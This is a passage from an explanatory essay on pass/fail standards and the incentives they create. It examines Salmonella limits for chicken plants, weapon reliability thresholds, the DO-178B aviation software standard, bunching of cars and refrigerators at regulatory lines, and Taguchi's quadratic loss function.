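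Publication affected plants through their customers. Most buyers of whole chickens are grocery chains, restaurants and distributors, and about two-thirds of plants already had contracts with standards stricter than the official one. After 2008, the share of positive tests fell by about 4 percentage points at plants with good records from before 2004 and by about 6 at those with middling records. Plants with poor records showed no significant change. Ollinger and Bovay suggest that these plants sold to less demanding buyers, who did not mind that they were on the list.

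### The tighter limit of 2011

In July 2011 FSIS cut the limit from 12 positive samples in 51 to 5 in 51. Ollinger, Lim and Evans (2024), in *Salmonella Control in Chickens*, examined 164 plants from 2009 to 2014, divided into fifths by their average test results over 2007–11. Only the second-worst fifth improved. Its positive rate fell by 3.6 percentage points relative to the best fifth, which was significant at the 10% level. If the four comparisons with the best fifth were independent, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one passing that test by luck.

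The top three fifths had little reason to change, because they already met the new standard for Category 1. The worst fifth is harder to explain. Its plants averaged about 11% positive samples, which gives a plant about a 50% chance of passing a limit of 5 positives in 51 samples. The acceptance curve for this plan is steepest at 10%, so these plants should have had the strongest incentive to improve. Ollinger and colleagues give the more likely explanation, which is that FSIS had no formal penalty for failure, so failing may have been cheaper than cleaning up. They add that some customers may have preferred chicken without antibacterial rinses. A less likely explanation is that some of these plants, which were far worse than the average, thought the limit was out of reach.

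The change in the threshold for publicly naming plants was also smaller than it looks. Before July 2011, FSIS named plants with 7 or more positives, and afterwards it named those with 6 or more. For a plant with a 10% positive rate, the chance of staying off the list fell from about 75% to 60%, a much milder change than lowering the limit from 12 positives to 5.

Another result in the same paper seems to contradict the lack of change among the worst plants. The gap in positive rates between the worst and best fifths shrank from 13.3 percentage points in 2008–09 to 2.8 points in 2012–14. The industry average was only about 4%, so the best plants can't have got 10 points worse, and the worst fifth must have improved. The paper found no significant change in that group because its estimate was too imprecise to show whether results had changed. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of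 about 9 points to a rise of about 13, relative to the best fifth.

Regression to the mean could also have narrowed the gap, so the narrowing doesn't show that the tighter limit worked. The ranking of plants used results from 2007–11, which include the "before" years. A plant with an unlucky run of samples in 2008–09 was therefore more likely to land in the worst fifth, and its later results would look better even if nothing in the plant had changed.

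The size of this effect depends on how many samples each ranking uses. Suppose all plants were identical, with 7% of carcasses contaminated, and FSIS ranked each plant on two sets of 51 samples, one of them from the "before" years. Luck alone would make the worst fifth of plants test about 7 percentage points higher than the best fifth in those years, and the gap would vanish afterwards. Real plants differ, so luck probably explains less than that.

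A general decline in Salmonella rates would also narrow the gap. The industry average fell from 6.8% to 4.2%, and if every plant's rate had fallen in the same proportion, the gap would have shrunk by more than a third. Luck and the general decline together could explain much of the narrowing, though probably not all. Ollinger and colleagues credit the stricter standard with helping the worse-performing plants catch up, which is possible, but their comparison can't separate its effect from these other causes.

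Bovay's results for the 2011 change are less favorable. Middling plants improved, but the worst ones got worse, and the estimated net effect was a 140% increase in positives, approximately. This estimate compares results just before and just after the change, so it also includes the effects of anything else that happened at that time. Over the following four years as a whole, positives were lower than before the change. Still, both studies find improvement among middling plants and no clear response among the worst, which fits Xiao's model, in which the least able producers don't try to meet a pass/fail standard.

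By the end of 2014, 88.0% of chicken plants were in Category 1 under the tighter limit, according to FSIS (2021). The industry was improving anyway, so we can't tell from that figure how many plants would have reached that level if the limit had not been tightened.

### When inspectors take the samples

The 51-carcass set had a weakness regardless of where FSIS put the limit. Inspectors sampled on consecutive operating days and then might not return for a long time. A plant knew when a set was under way and could also know the outcome before it ended. If the limit was 5 and the sixth positive turned up on day 20, the next 31 carcasses could not change the plant's category.

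To test whether plants responded to this, Bovay looked at their results after a category was settled. In the draft of the paper, Bovay (2022) estimated that in 2006–08 a carcass was 6.1 percentage points more likely to test positive after the plant had missed Category 1, and 7.9 points more likely after it had missed Category 2. Results also got worse before the category was settled if the plant could have many more positives without missing it. Nobody observed the plants' effort directly, but it is plausible that they slackened in this way, because a plant can quickly adjust the strength and duration of its disinfectant rinses.

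Publishing a list of plants seems to have reduced the slackening. Bovay found no significant worsening between 2008 and 2011 among plants that had already earned a place on the list. Perhaps their customers had started to ask for detailed results. In the published version of the paper, the slackening returned after the limits were tightened in 2011.

FSIS (2015) announced that it would sample throughout the year and judge plants on a moving window of results. The National Provisioner reported that the window was 52 weeks under the final rules. Because the window has no end date and each new result counts for a year, a plant that has already failed still gains by keeping its next carcass clean, which helps it get back under the limit sooner.

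Ollinger, Lim and Knott (2024), in *Incentives for Salmonella control in chicken broilers*, studied the switch from 51-day sample sets to sampling spread more evenly over the year. Positives fell at the plants that had been performing poorly, which had barely responded to publication in 2008 and had not clearly responded to the tighter limit in 2011. The real improvement may have been larger than the test results show. If plants had been taking extra care during the 51-day sets, the old results understated their usual contamination, and the switch to year-round sampling should have pushed measured positives up.

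### Fewer positives, but no fewer illnesses

Bovay's figures show that the share of chicken carcasses testing positive for Salmonella fell from 16.2% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2015. A proportional drop in illness would have eliminated about 85% of salmonellosis from chicken, but Ollinger, Lim and Evans wrote in 2024 that infections from chicken had held steady for several years. Michael Hansen, a scientist at Consumer Reports, told a USDA meeting in 2026 that infections from poultry had risen steadily over the past decade.

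Part of the explanation is that FSIS was testing the wrong product. In 2016 it noted that about 80% of chicken reached the market as raw parts, such as breasts and wings, for which it had never set a limit. It had concentrated on whole carcasses because it believed that better control there would carry over to ground products. That doesn't seem to have worked very well. At the end of 2014, 88.0% of chicken plants were in Category 1 for carcasses, but the figure for ground chicken was 0%.

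The test also recorded whether Salmonella was present but not how much, so a carcass with a few bacteria counted the same as one with thousands. If most positive carcasses are lightly contaminated but the heavily contaminated ones cause most of the illness, a plant can greatly reduce its positives without preventing many infections. FSIS began counting the bacteria in its poultry samples only in August 2022, according to Food Safety Magazine.

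The limit also didn't distinguish between types of Salmonella, though some are much more dangerous to people than others. A plant would improve its score as much by eliminating a fairly harmless type as by eliminating a dangerous one.

According to FSIS (2024), inspectors took the regulatory samples at the end of the line, after the plant had chilled the carcass and treated it against bacteria. Sampling there is a sensible way to measure what leaves the plant, but it doesn't show how contaminated the birds were when they arrived. A plant can therefore pass by relying on its final treatments, and the carcass may still pick up bacteria after sampling, when workers cut it up.

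The long-run fall in positives is uncertain. WATTAgNet, a poultry trade publication, argues that changes in sampling methods make it impossible to say with confidence how Salmonella in poultry has changed since 1998. FSIS also tested only about one bird in a million. Bovay's data contain about 173,000 tests over 19 years, or roughly 9,000 a year, in an industry that slaughters about 9 billion chickens annually.

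Illness also depends on things that no plant controls, such as how much chicken people eat and how carefully they cook it. But people would have had to eat far more chicken or cook it much less carefully to cancel out an 85% fall in contamination. More likely, the number of positive carcasses was a poor measure of the risk to people who eat chicken. The disclosure policy changed what plants did and lowered the number of positive carcasses, but there is little sign that consumers got sick less often as a result.

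### The rules in 2026

FSIS has since tried to bring its limits closer to what makes people ill. In 2016 it adopted standards for chicken parts and ground poultry, along with the moving window and the policy of publishing plants' names. These standards still applied to a plant's overall performance, so chicken that tested positive could be sold.

A later proposal would have made meeting the limit a condition of sale. Under the terms quoted in the National Chicken Council's *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products Critical Review* (2025), chicken carcasses, parts, ground chicken and ground turkey would have counted as adulterated if they contained at least 10 colony-forming units of Salmonella per gram or millilitre (roughly, 10 living bacteria) and any detectable amount of a type that FSIS had listed as a particular danger to public health. The proposal aimed to cut salmonellosis from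 chicken and turkey by 25%.

The new proposal was modeled on USDA's 1994 ban on the most dangerous E. coli in ground beef. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that supported the proposal, says that E. coli illness fell by more than 40% in the decade after that ban, according to ConsumerAffairs' *USDA withdraws proposed rule limiting Salmonella in raw poultry food*. The ban covered the meat itself, not just the plant's average, which may have made it more effective than the chicken limits. However, the hygiene rules of 1996 took effect in the same decade, so the ban can't be credited with the whole decline.

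USDA withdrew the Salmonella proposal in April 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Nearly 19 Million Eggs Recalled Over Salmonella* (2026). The agency said the rule would have placed heavy costs on businesses and consumers without dealing with the bacteria effectively. The National Chicken Council agreed that it would have raised costs without a meaningful benefit to health. Sandra Eskin, a former USDA official who worked on the proposal, called the withdrawal a mistake.

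USDA has also delayed a narrower rule for raw breaded and stuffed chicken. The rule would treat the chicken as adulterated if it tested positive for Salmonella at one colony-forming unit per gram before stuffing and breading. Companies would have to recall any product over the limit without waiting for an outbreak. At the 2026 meeting, Consumer Reports asked USDA to end the delay and apply the same standard to other poultry.

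## Do reliability requirements produce more dependable weapons and software?

Weapons makers have often been able to miss a reliability requirement and still sell the weapon, much as American chicken plants could fail their Salmonella limit and go on selling chicken. The US Department of Defense sets a minimum reliability for each major weapon before development begins, often as a mean time between failures (MTBF). A truck with an MTBF of 100 hours breaks down, on average, once every 100 hours of running. Roltsch (2025), in *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing*, distinguishes the threshold, the lowest MTBF the buyer will accept, from the objective, the MTBF the buyer wants.

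The contractor and the military test prototypes during development and fix the faults they find. Military users then operate production-standard equipment in the initial operational test, under conditions as close to real use as safety allows. Testers judge whether the weapon is effective, meaning that it can carry out its mission when everything works, and suitable, meaning broadly that it works when needed and that troops can maintain it. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes rules under which every system has to meet its reliability requirement before the Defense Department approves it.

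Testers also need to agree on what counts as a failure. Freeman and Dickinson note in *Test and Evaluation for Reliability* that requirements often count only failures that end a mission, although most failures in testing don't end one. A vehicle can therefore meet its threshold and still spend a lot of time in the workshop.

### How long a test has to be

Suppose that failures come at random and at a steady rate. A system with a true MTBF of θ hours then gets through a test of *T* hours without failing with probability

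$$P(\text{no failures}) = e^{-T/\theta}$$

If the threshold is 100 hours and the test also lasts 100 hours, a system that exactly meets the threshold has a 37% chance of finishing without a failure. The chance is 14% for a system half as reliable and 61% for one twice as reliable. So a run without failures is weak evidence that a system meets the threshold, and a single failure is weak evidence that it doesn't.

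Testers often accept a 20% chance of passing a system that falls below the threshold, according to Roltsch. If they allow no failures, the test then has to last 161 hours, because $e^{-1.61}$ is about 0.2. But such a test is hard on good systems. To have an 80% chance of passing, a contractor would need an MTBF of about 720 hours, more than seven times the threshold. A longer test that allows some failures separates good systems from bad ones much better:

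| True MTBF (threshold: 100 hours) | Chance of no failures in 161 hours | Chance of at most 7 failures in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 100 hours | 20% | 22% |
| 150 hours | 34% | 65% |
| 200 hours | 45% | 87% |
| 300 hours | 58% | 98% |

The longer test also gives the contractor a stronger incentive to improve reliability, provided that passing matters. Raising the MTBF from 100 to 200 hours increases the chance of passing by 65 percentage points in the long test but only 25 in the short one.

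For a threshold of 1,000 hours, the equivalent long test would take 10,000 hours, or more than a year of continuous running. Testers can spread the hours over several copies of the system, but Freeman and Dickinson warn that running ten systems for 10 hours each is not the same as running one for 100, because some faults appear only after long use. Roltsch considers conventional testing impractical for computer hardware that runs for 10,000 hours or more between failures.

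Many operational tests are too short to demonstrate the requirement with statistical confidence. Freeman and Dickinson give an example in which the required mean time between failures (MTBF) is 100 hours. After 723 hours and 5 failures, testers estimate an MTBF of 145 hours, but the 80% confidence interval runs from 78 to 297, so the system may well be below the threshold. After 7,052 hours and 49 failures, the estimate is almost the same, but the interval has narrowed to 119 to 175, which is entirely above the threshold.

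### How often weapons miss the threshold

Between 2006 and 2011, the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) reported to Congress on 52 systems. Half missed their reliability threshold, and the office judged 30% unsuitable. All 52 still went into full-rate production, according to the National Research Council. This count leaves out any programme that ended before the office evaluated it, so some screening may have happened earlier.

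Figures for earlier years are inconsistent. By one count, 30% of 170 systems since 1985 had failed to demonstrate their required reliability. But the department also estimated that 41% of operational tests of its largest programmes met the requirement in 1985–90, and 20% in 1996–2000. Freeman and Dickinson cite a 2015 assessment by their employer, the Institute for Defense Analyses, which found that about 50% of systems met their requirements and that this share had been stable over time.

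Bad luck could explain some of these misses, but it is unlikely to be the main explanation, since many systems were falling "well short" of their requirements, according to a 2007 Army memorandum. If a test is long enough for testers to expect ten failures at the required rate, a system that exactly meets its threshold has a 42% chance of failing more than ten times. Contractors who aimed no higher than the threshold would therefore miss it often.

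DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has the newest figures. The office found 3 of 13 systems suitable in fiscal 2025 (23%), compared with 77 of 159 (48%) over the previous nine years. Suitability also covers matters such as safety and training, so these are not rates of meeting reliability thresholds, although reliability was among the problems in the ten systems that fell short. The 2025 sample is also small. If the underlying rate were still 48%, there would be about a 6% chance of a result this low.

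### Why contractors fall short

Some requirements may be unrealistic. Freeman and Dickinson compare a 99% chance of completing a two-hour mission with a 95% chance, and suggest that testers ask whether the difference matters. By the formula above, a 99% chance requires an MTBF of about 199 hours, and a 95% chance requires about 39. The extra four percentage points therefore require a system about five times as reliable and a test about five times as long. Officials also have less reason to keep a requirement realistic if they don't expect to enforce it.

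Contractors also tend to find problems late. Commercial firms usually design for reliability from the start, while defence programmes have relied on testing whole systems and fixing what breaks. Redesign at that stage is expensive and can introduce new faults. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2008 that no amount of testing makes up for a badly planned reliability programme, a view similar to Deming's objection to inspection. In 2007 the Army had already added an earlier threshold, which normally required a weapon to reach 70% of its required reliability by the end of the first full-system test in development. Yet the National Research Council found that systems across the Defense Department still entered operational testing without having demonstrated the reliability they needed.

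Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, blamed reforms of the mid-1990s, which abolished many military standards and cut the staff who oversaw reliability. But weapons take 10 to 15 years to develop, so engineers had probably designed most of the systems tested in 1996–2000 before the reforms. The reforms better explain the poor results of 2006–11.

Urgency and weak contracts probably matter more, because they can explain both why contractors missed their thresholds and why the department accepted the results. *Defense Acquisitions* (2020), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that seven weapon programmes often put schedule and cost ahead of good reliability practice. Their systems were generally less reliable than promised.

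A commercial manufacturer that sells an unreliable engine pays for it in warranty claims and lost sales. In defence, the government usually carries most of this risk because it commits to buying large quantities before reliability problems are evident. A contractor that also sells the spare parts may even earn revenue from poor reliability. On the F-22 fighter, the Department of Defense took on most of the financial risk and chose to spend development money on things other than reliability. After seven years of production, the Air Force needed an unplanned $400 million to fix quality problems and get the aircraft to meet its baseline reliability requirement.

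The National Research Council recommended making the reliability requirement mandatory in contracts and letting officials relax it during development only after high-level review. In a defence act for fiscal 2018, Congress has since required programme managers to put certain reliability requirements into development and production contracts. Because weapons take so long to develop, the effect would only be starting to appear in test results.

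This evidence doesn't show how reliable the weapons would have been if the department had enforced its thresholds, because there is no comparable group of programmes where it did. The thresholds may have made contractors work harder but, like the chicken plants, contractors often had little to lose by failing to meet them.

### The case for accepting a weapon that falls short

The alternative to an unreliable new weapon is often an old one that does the job less well. The National Research Council agrees that effectiveness should come before suitability, because a weapon that can't carry out its mission is of little use even if it rarely breaks down. But the council thinks the department has taken this too far.

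DOT&E judged the Navy's Next Generation Jammer, which aircraft carry to disrupt enemy radar, unsuitable for operational missions, mainly because of its reliability. But against the threats in the tests, it did as well as the jammer it replaces and sometimes better, according to FlightGlobal. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Weapons Tester Says Next-Gen Jammer Issues Now Software Related* describes an earlier DOT&E report that attributed the remaining reliability problems to software, which engineers can often correct after a weapon is in service. Holding back the jammer until it passed would have left crews with the older one.

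Late fixes can still be expensive. Charles McQueary, a former head of DOT&E, calculated that 2.4 more hours between failures would have saved $592 million over 20 years on one model of Seahawk helicopter. His office's 2007 review of mature programmes put the average return at $15 for each dollar spent on reliability.

The department also has trouble committing to reject unreliable weapons, because once a useful but unreliable weapon has been built, accepting it may be the best choice available. If contractors can predict that choice, they have less reason to make the next weapon reliable. The department could partly solve this problem by accepting the weapon and charging the contractor for the shortfall in reliability, as in the models where a penalty replaces rejection.

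Fewer weapons may undergo full testing in future. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian positions from 126 to 30. According to his memo, the cut would save $300 million a year and make the armed forces more efficient. By February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on a faster acquisition route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

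### A standard that regulates the work

A regulator can't realistically test flight software for the reliability passengers would want. Testing for no more than one dangerous failure in a billion hours would take 1.6 billion hours, with no failures allowed and a 20% chance of wrongly passing. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) counted roughly 22,000 jets in service. Even if all of them ran the software around the clock, the test would take more than eight years.

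Aviation regulators have therefore relied on requirements for how developers write and check the code. The 1992 standard DO-178B sorts software into five levels by what could happen if it failed. At Level A, a failure could be catastrophic for the aircraft. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor failures, and at Level E a failure would not affect the aircraft's operation or the pilot's workload.

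The required work increases with the danger. Developers at Levels A to D must document their plans, requirements, design and test results. At Levels A to C they also need written standards for requirements, design and coding. Level A also requires more independent checking and modified condition/decision coverage, a stricter kind of testing in which testers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

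For example, suppose software should raise an aircraft's spoilers (panels that reduce lift after landing) only if the wheels are spinning and the landing gear is carrying weight. At Level B, two tests could be enough to cover this decision, one with both conditions true and one with the wheels stopped. Software that wrongly treated the gear as always carrying weight would pass both. Level A also requires a test with the wheels spinning and no weight on the gear, which would expose the fault.

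### The dispute over Levels A and B

*Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001) drew on the UK Ministry of Defence's work on military avionics. The software included flight control, engine control and anti-skid brakes, in programs of 3,000 to 300,000 lines. German's later version in the defence software journal CrossTalk (2003) reported no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code. German concluded that even the most extensive testing leaves anomalies that can be found by static analysis, which examines code without running it.

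Dewi Daniels, a software safety consultant who led one of the analysis teams, disputes the reading that Level A software should have had fewer anomalies if the extra work at that level made it better. Because of time pressure, the teams analyzed the code, which came from the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft, while it was still being developed. Daniels (2019) wrote in *Thorough Test Suite?* that most of the code had not yet been through the DO-178B verification process, and added in a second message that some of it may have been.

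This objection is strong. Much of the difference between Levels A and B lies in verification, so unverified code can't show whether the difference matters. The anomalies also ranged from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. German put the share with safety implications at about 1%, so a large reduction in dangerous defects could easily go unnoticed in the total.

The comparison would be difficult even with finished code. Developers assign Level A to software whose failure would be catastrophic, and such software may be harder to write than Level B software. Equal anomaly rates could mean that the extra work offset the extra difficulty. German's article gives anomaly rates by programming language but not by level, so readers can't check how precise the comparison was.

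Daniels accepts the findings on language. Programs in Ada averaged 25 anomalies per thousand lines, while the averages for C ranged from 26 to 167. The one program in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada that makes errors easier to detect, had 4. The worst C program had 500. Daniels analyzed it and found that its design didn't match its requirements and its code didn't match its design. The supplier had never developed safety-critical software and had used a single contractor to write it. In this case at least, the process kept a bad program off the aircraft, because an engineer responsible for certification rejected it and another company supplied a replacement.

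### A good safety record without a measure of defects

In 2014 Daniels noted that nobody had attributed the loss of any jet in passenger service to software failure, and called this "a comforting and surprising result". But no public data showed the defect rate that Level A achieves, or any difference in defects between the five levels. Every maker of comparable software must satisfy the regulators, so there is no obvious control group.

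Factors other than the standard may explain part of the record. Daniels quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who thought the standard seemed effective because its rules are sound and people apply them diligently, but perhaps also because of the industry's safety culture, experience and conservatism. Pilots can also rescue an aircraft when its automation fails. When a unit that supplies flight data failed on a Boeing 777, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

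DO-178B also addresses only whether software meets its requirements. In most of the computer-related incidents that Daniels reviewed, the software had followed requirements that were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which happened after Daniels wrote, flight-control software also behaved broadly as its designers had specified when it pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

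The Pentagon has also tried requirements on process, with less success. From 2008, DOT&E required test plans to include specific steps for improving reliability and collecting data on it. In a 2010 survey, 90% of the programmes with newly approved plans intended to collect and report reliability data. But by the time of the National Research Council's study, the share of systems meeting their thresholds had not significantly improved. The council suggested that it might be too early to see an effect, or that programmes were not following their plans. Weapons that began development after 2008 should have been reaching their operational tests in recent years, but the suitability figures up to fiscal 2025 have not obviously improved.

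One likely reason for the contrast is that aviation certifiers check the work and can keep software off an aircraft, whereas a weapons programme could have a good plan, miss its reliability threshold and still go into production. The difference in safety records doesn't prove this, since civil airliners and new weapons face very different demands.

Daniels proposed an experiment to find out what the levels of DO-178B contribute. One team would verify existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to Level D. Another would verify the same software to Level C and then do the additional work for Levels B and A. The researchers would compare the defects found with the effort spent. This would show how many more defects each level's checks catch, but because the code would already exist, it would not show whether programmers write better code when they know from the start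 that it has to reach Level A.

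## Why do so many products land just past the line, and does paying by degree help?

If buyers or regulators reward a product only for passing, a producer has little reason to do better than the threshold requires. Economists look for this effect by checking for bunching, which is an excess of products with measured values just on the passing side.

The US Gas Guzzler Tax is a simple example. Since 1991 it has applied to new cars that get less than 22.5 miles per gallon. The tax is $1,000 on a car rated at 22.4, though a car rated at 22.5, which is exempt, saves only about 2.4 gallons over 12,000 miles. The tax then rises in steps to $7,700 for the least efficient cars. Without these steps, ratings of 22.4 and 22.5 should be about equally common. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers adjusted their ratings precisely enough to just qualify for better treatment.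 They did this for both the tax and the fuel-economy label on new cars, which rounds ratings to whole numbers, so 27.5 looks a full mile per gallon better than 27.4.

### Counting the excess

To measure bunching, a researcher has to estimate how many products would have had each value without a threshold. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, did this for Japanese cars. Japan sets each car a fuel-economy target that falls in steps as weight increases. At 1,520 kg, for example, the target used to drop from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre. Each company's sales-weighted average fuel economy must beat the average target for the cars it sells. A carmaker can therefore get closer to compliance by making a car heavier, but only if the extra weight takes it over a step.

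Ito and Sallee used data on every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, with 1,100 to 1,700 versions a year. They counted the models in each 10-kg band of weight and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands at the steps. The excess at a step is the actual count minus the count on the curve. This first estimate is too high because the extra models would otherwise have been in other bands, so the counts used to fit the curve are too low. Ito and Sallee therefore raised the curve in the bands just below each step until its total matched the actual number of models, and repeated the calculation until the estimate stopped changing.

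They found about 389 models at 1,520 kg, where the curve predicted 104. The table gives their results for the larger steps in 2001–08, excluding the tiny "kei" cars.

| Step | Change in target (km per litre) | Models at the step, compared with the number expected | Average weight added to the extra models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 kg | 17.9 to 16.0 | 2.4 times | 104 kg |
| 1,270 kg | 16.0 to 13.0 | 2.5 times | 147 kg |
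| 1,520 kg | 13.0 to 10.5 | 3.8 times | 115 kg |
| 1,770 kg | 10.5 to 8.9 | 3.5 times | 129 kg |
| 2,020 kg | 8.9 to 7.8 | 8.5 times | 121 kg |

When new standards with different steps came in from 2009, the spikes moved to the new steps. A popular platform shared by several models could explain an excess at one weight, but it's hard to think of any reason for the move except the regulation.

### What bunching leaves open

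Bunching just past a threshold is good evidence that producers respond to it. It doesn't show that average quality went up, because producers can either raise quality to meet the threshold or lower it until they only just meet it.

Suppose that without a label, 100 refrigerator models would use 10% less electricity than the legal maximum, 100 would use 15% less and 100 would use 25% less, for an average saving of 16.7%. A government then introduces a label for models that save at least 15%. If the makers of the least efficient models improve them just enough to qualify, the average saving rises to 18.3%. If instead the makers of the most efficient models reduce the savings to 15%, because the label makes all qualifying models look alike, the average falls to 13.3%. In both cases the number of models at the line doubles to 200, so a researcher who looked only at that number could not tell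 which had happened.

Ito and Sallee found no obvious gaps in the Japanese data that would show where the extra models came from. The models may have come from a wide range of values, which could leave no visible gap.

A third possibility is that the producer reaches the line by some cheaper means than improving quality. Japanese carmakers did this by making cars heavier, which lowered the fuel-economy target the cars had to meet. For example, a 1,400-kg car that gets 12 km per litre would miss a target of 13. If the maker added 120 kg, and this cut the car's fuel economy to 11 and its target to 10.5, the car would pass while burning about 9% more fuel.

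Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers made about 10% of models heavier in this way, by 110 kg on average. They assume no car moved up more than one step, so the true increase may be larger. Heavier cars are also more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee put this cost at about $2,000 for each car affected, or $1 billion a year in a market of 5 million cars. That total is rough because it treats 10% of models as 10% of sales.

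These figures don't mean that the standards failed. The average model's fuel economy rose from 13.5 to 14.4 km per litre between 2001 and 2013, even though its weight rose from 1,241 to 1,477 kg. The added weight that Ito and Sallee detected averages only about 11 kg across all models, so most of the growth in weight probably had other causes. They also compare the stepped standards with a single target for cars of all weights, not with having no standard. Bunching can therefore show that the steps distorted carmakers' choices, but not how much fuel the standards saved overall.

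A single target would be cheap for small cars to meet and very expensive for large ones, which gives regulators a reason to vary it. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, the weight-based standard is more efficient than a single target if companies can't trade with each other. But if companies that beat a single target can sell credits to those that miss it, the weight-based standard costs twice as much as the single target, according to High (2018), in *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds*. With trading, a carmaker gains from an improvement whether it is above or below the target, so it has no special reason to stop at the target.

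### Refrigerators at the Energy Star line

Energy Star is a voluntary American label for efficient products. To earn it, a refrigerator had to use at least 10% less electricity than the legal maximum until 2004, then 15% less, and 20% less from April 2008. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, tracked the models on sale from 2003 and found two clusters, one at the legal maximum and one at the Energy Star line. Few models used less electricity than the label required unless the government had announced a stricter requirement. Each manufacturer tended to offer models in both clusters, so the pattern did not come from some companies specialising in efficient refrigerators and others in cheap ones.

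Part of this response was a real improvement. The government usually announced a new requirement a year ahead, and manufacturers brought out models that met it within the same year. They later dropped models that had lost the label. Refrigerators that met the 2008 requirement used an average of 504 kWh a year, compared with 615 for models that never qualified, even though the qualifying models were larger.

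However, the requirement also depends on a refrigerator's size, its layout and whether it has an ice maker, so it somewhat resembles the Japanese weight steps. Of the models that met the 2008 requirement, 71% had ice makers, compared with 40% of those that never qualified. Some of this difference may just reflect what buyers of efficient refrigerators want, since the qualifying models also had more stainless steel, which has nothing to do with the electricity limit.

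The label itself raises a refrigerator's price, which helps to explain the clusters. In 2010, 21 models unexpectedly lost the label because two manufacturers had understated the models' electricity use. For the 16 that Houde could follow, manufacturers cut recommended prices by about 6%, and the prices shoppers paid fell by roughly 1–4%. Houde also found 50 pairs of refrigerators, each pair from the same brand, that matched in every recorded feature except electricity use and, in most cases, the label. The labelled models had higher markups even after Houde allowed for the electricity they saved. A manufacturer gets the full premium on a refrigerator that just qualifies, and making it more efficient doesn't raise the premium.

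Extra efficiency does save the owner money, and some shoppers notice. Houde divides shoppers into those who compare running costs, those who look only for the Energy Star label and those who ignore energy altogether. If the label-only group is large, a manufacturer may find it unprofitable to build a very efficient refrigerator for the shoppers who compare running costs.

*The Incidence of Coarse Certification* (Houde, 2018) simulates the American refrigerator market without the Energy Star label. More models would only just meet the legal minimum standard, but a small share would exceed the Energy Star requirement by so much that the models on offer would be more efficient overall. In that simulation, the label's main effect is to make the best models less efficient than they would otherwise be, much as in Xiao's model of pass/fail ratings.

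The result is less certain than the bunching itself, because nobody has observed the market without the label. Houde's earlier simulation was more favourable, and a draft of *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2013) concluded that Energy Star performed surprisingly well on economic efficiency. Houde acknowledges in the later work that who gains from such a label depends on how much market power manufacturers have and how well shoppers understand what it means.

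Air conditioners bunched near the Energy Star line much as refrigerators did, but in the most recent years of the data, clothes washers either just met the legal minimum or went beyond the Energy Star line. The washer requirement combined energy and water use, which Houde suggests made it harder to design a machine that landed exactly on the line. So an absence of bunching may only mean that producers can't control the measured value precisely.

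### Taguchi's loss function

Genichi Taguchi, a Japanese engineer and statistician, objected to treating everything inside a tolerance as equally good. A customer does not suddenly become dissatisfied when a part crosses the limit on an engineering drawing. Taguchi proposed that the loss a product causes to customers and others grows with the square of its distance from the target:

$$L = k(y-m)^2$$

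Here *y* is the measured value, *m* is the target, and *k* converts the squared distance between them into money. If a product at the tolerance limit, a distance Δ from the target, costs *A* to fix, then *k* = *A*/Δ².

Suppose a part may differ from its target by up to 5 units, and a part at the limit causes a loss of $50, so *k* = 2. A part 4.9 units off passes and causes a loss of $48. A part 5.1 units off fails and would cause a loss of $52. A part 1 unit off also passes, but causes a loss of only $2. Pass/fail inspection treats the 1-unit and 4.9-unit parts the same, even though their losses differ by much more than those of the 4.9-unit and 5.1-unit parts.

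For a whole production run with average μ and standard deviation σ, the average loss is

$$k\left[\sigma^2 + (\mu-m)^2\right]$$

so a producer can reduce it by making parts more alike or by moving their average towards the target. Passing more parts doesn't necessarily do either.

Taguchi's squared loss roughly approximates many smooth losses near the target, but it can be badly wrong further away. Some losses jump at a limit, as when a shaft becomes too wide to fit its hole. Fuel economy has no ideal value, since each litre saved does about as much good as the last. But the argument against a sharp line only requires the loss to be continuous, as it is for fuel economy, where a car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon does almost exactly as much harm as one rated at 22.5.

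### The two Sony factories

Textbooks often illustrate Taguchi's argument with a story about Sony televisions. In the late 1970s, American customers are said to have preferred sets made in Japan to sets of the same design made in San Diego. Both had the same tolerance for colour density, 5 units either side of the target. San Diego shipped almost no sets outside the tolerance, but its sets were spread evenly across the range. The Japanese sets clustered around the target in a bell curve, and about 0.3% of them fell outside the tolerance.

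San Diego did better by a pass/fail count but much worse by Taguchi's formula. If *A* is the loss from a set at the limit, the average loss is *A*/3 for San Diego's even spread and about *A*/9 for the bell curve.

Madhav Phadke's textbook *Quality Engineering Using Robust Design* (1989) credits the graph to the Japanese daily *Asahi* of 17 April 1979. The familiar version of the story omits the number of sets, how their colour was measured, and any sales figures to support the claim about customers. The curves are also suspiciously tidy, one perfectly flat and the other perfectly bell-shaped. Something like this may well have happened, but the story is better as an illustration than as evidence. Even if the curves are right, they don't show that colour density was what customers noticed.

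### Paying for roads by percentage within limits

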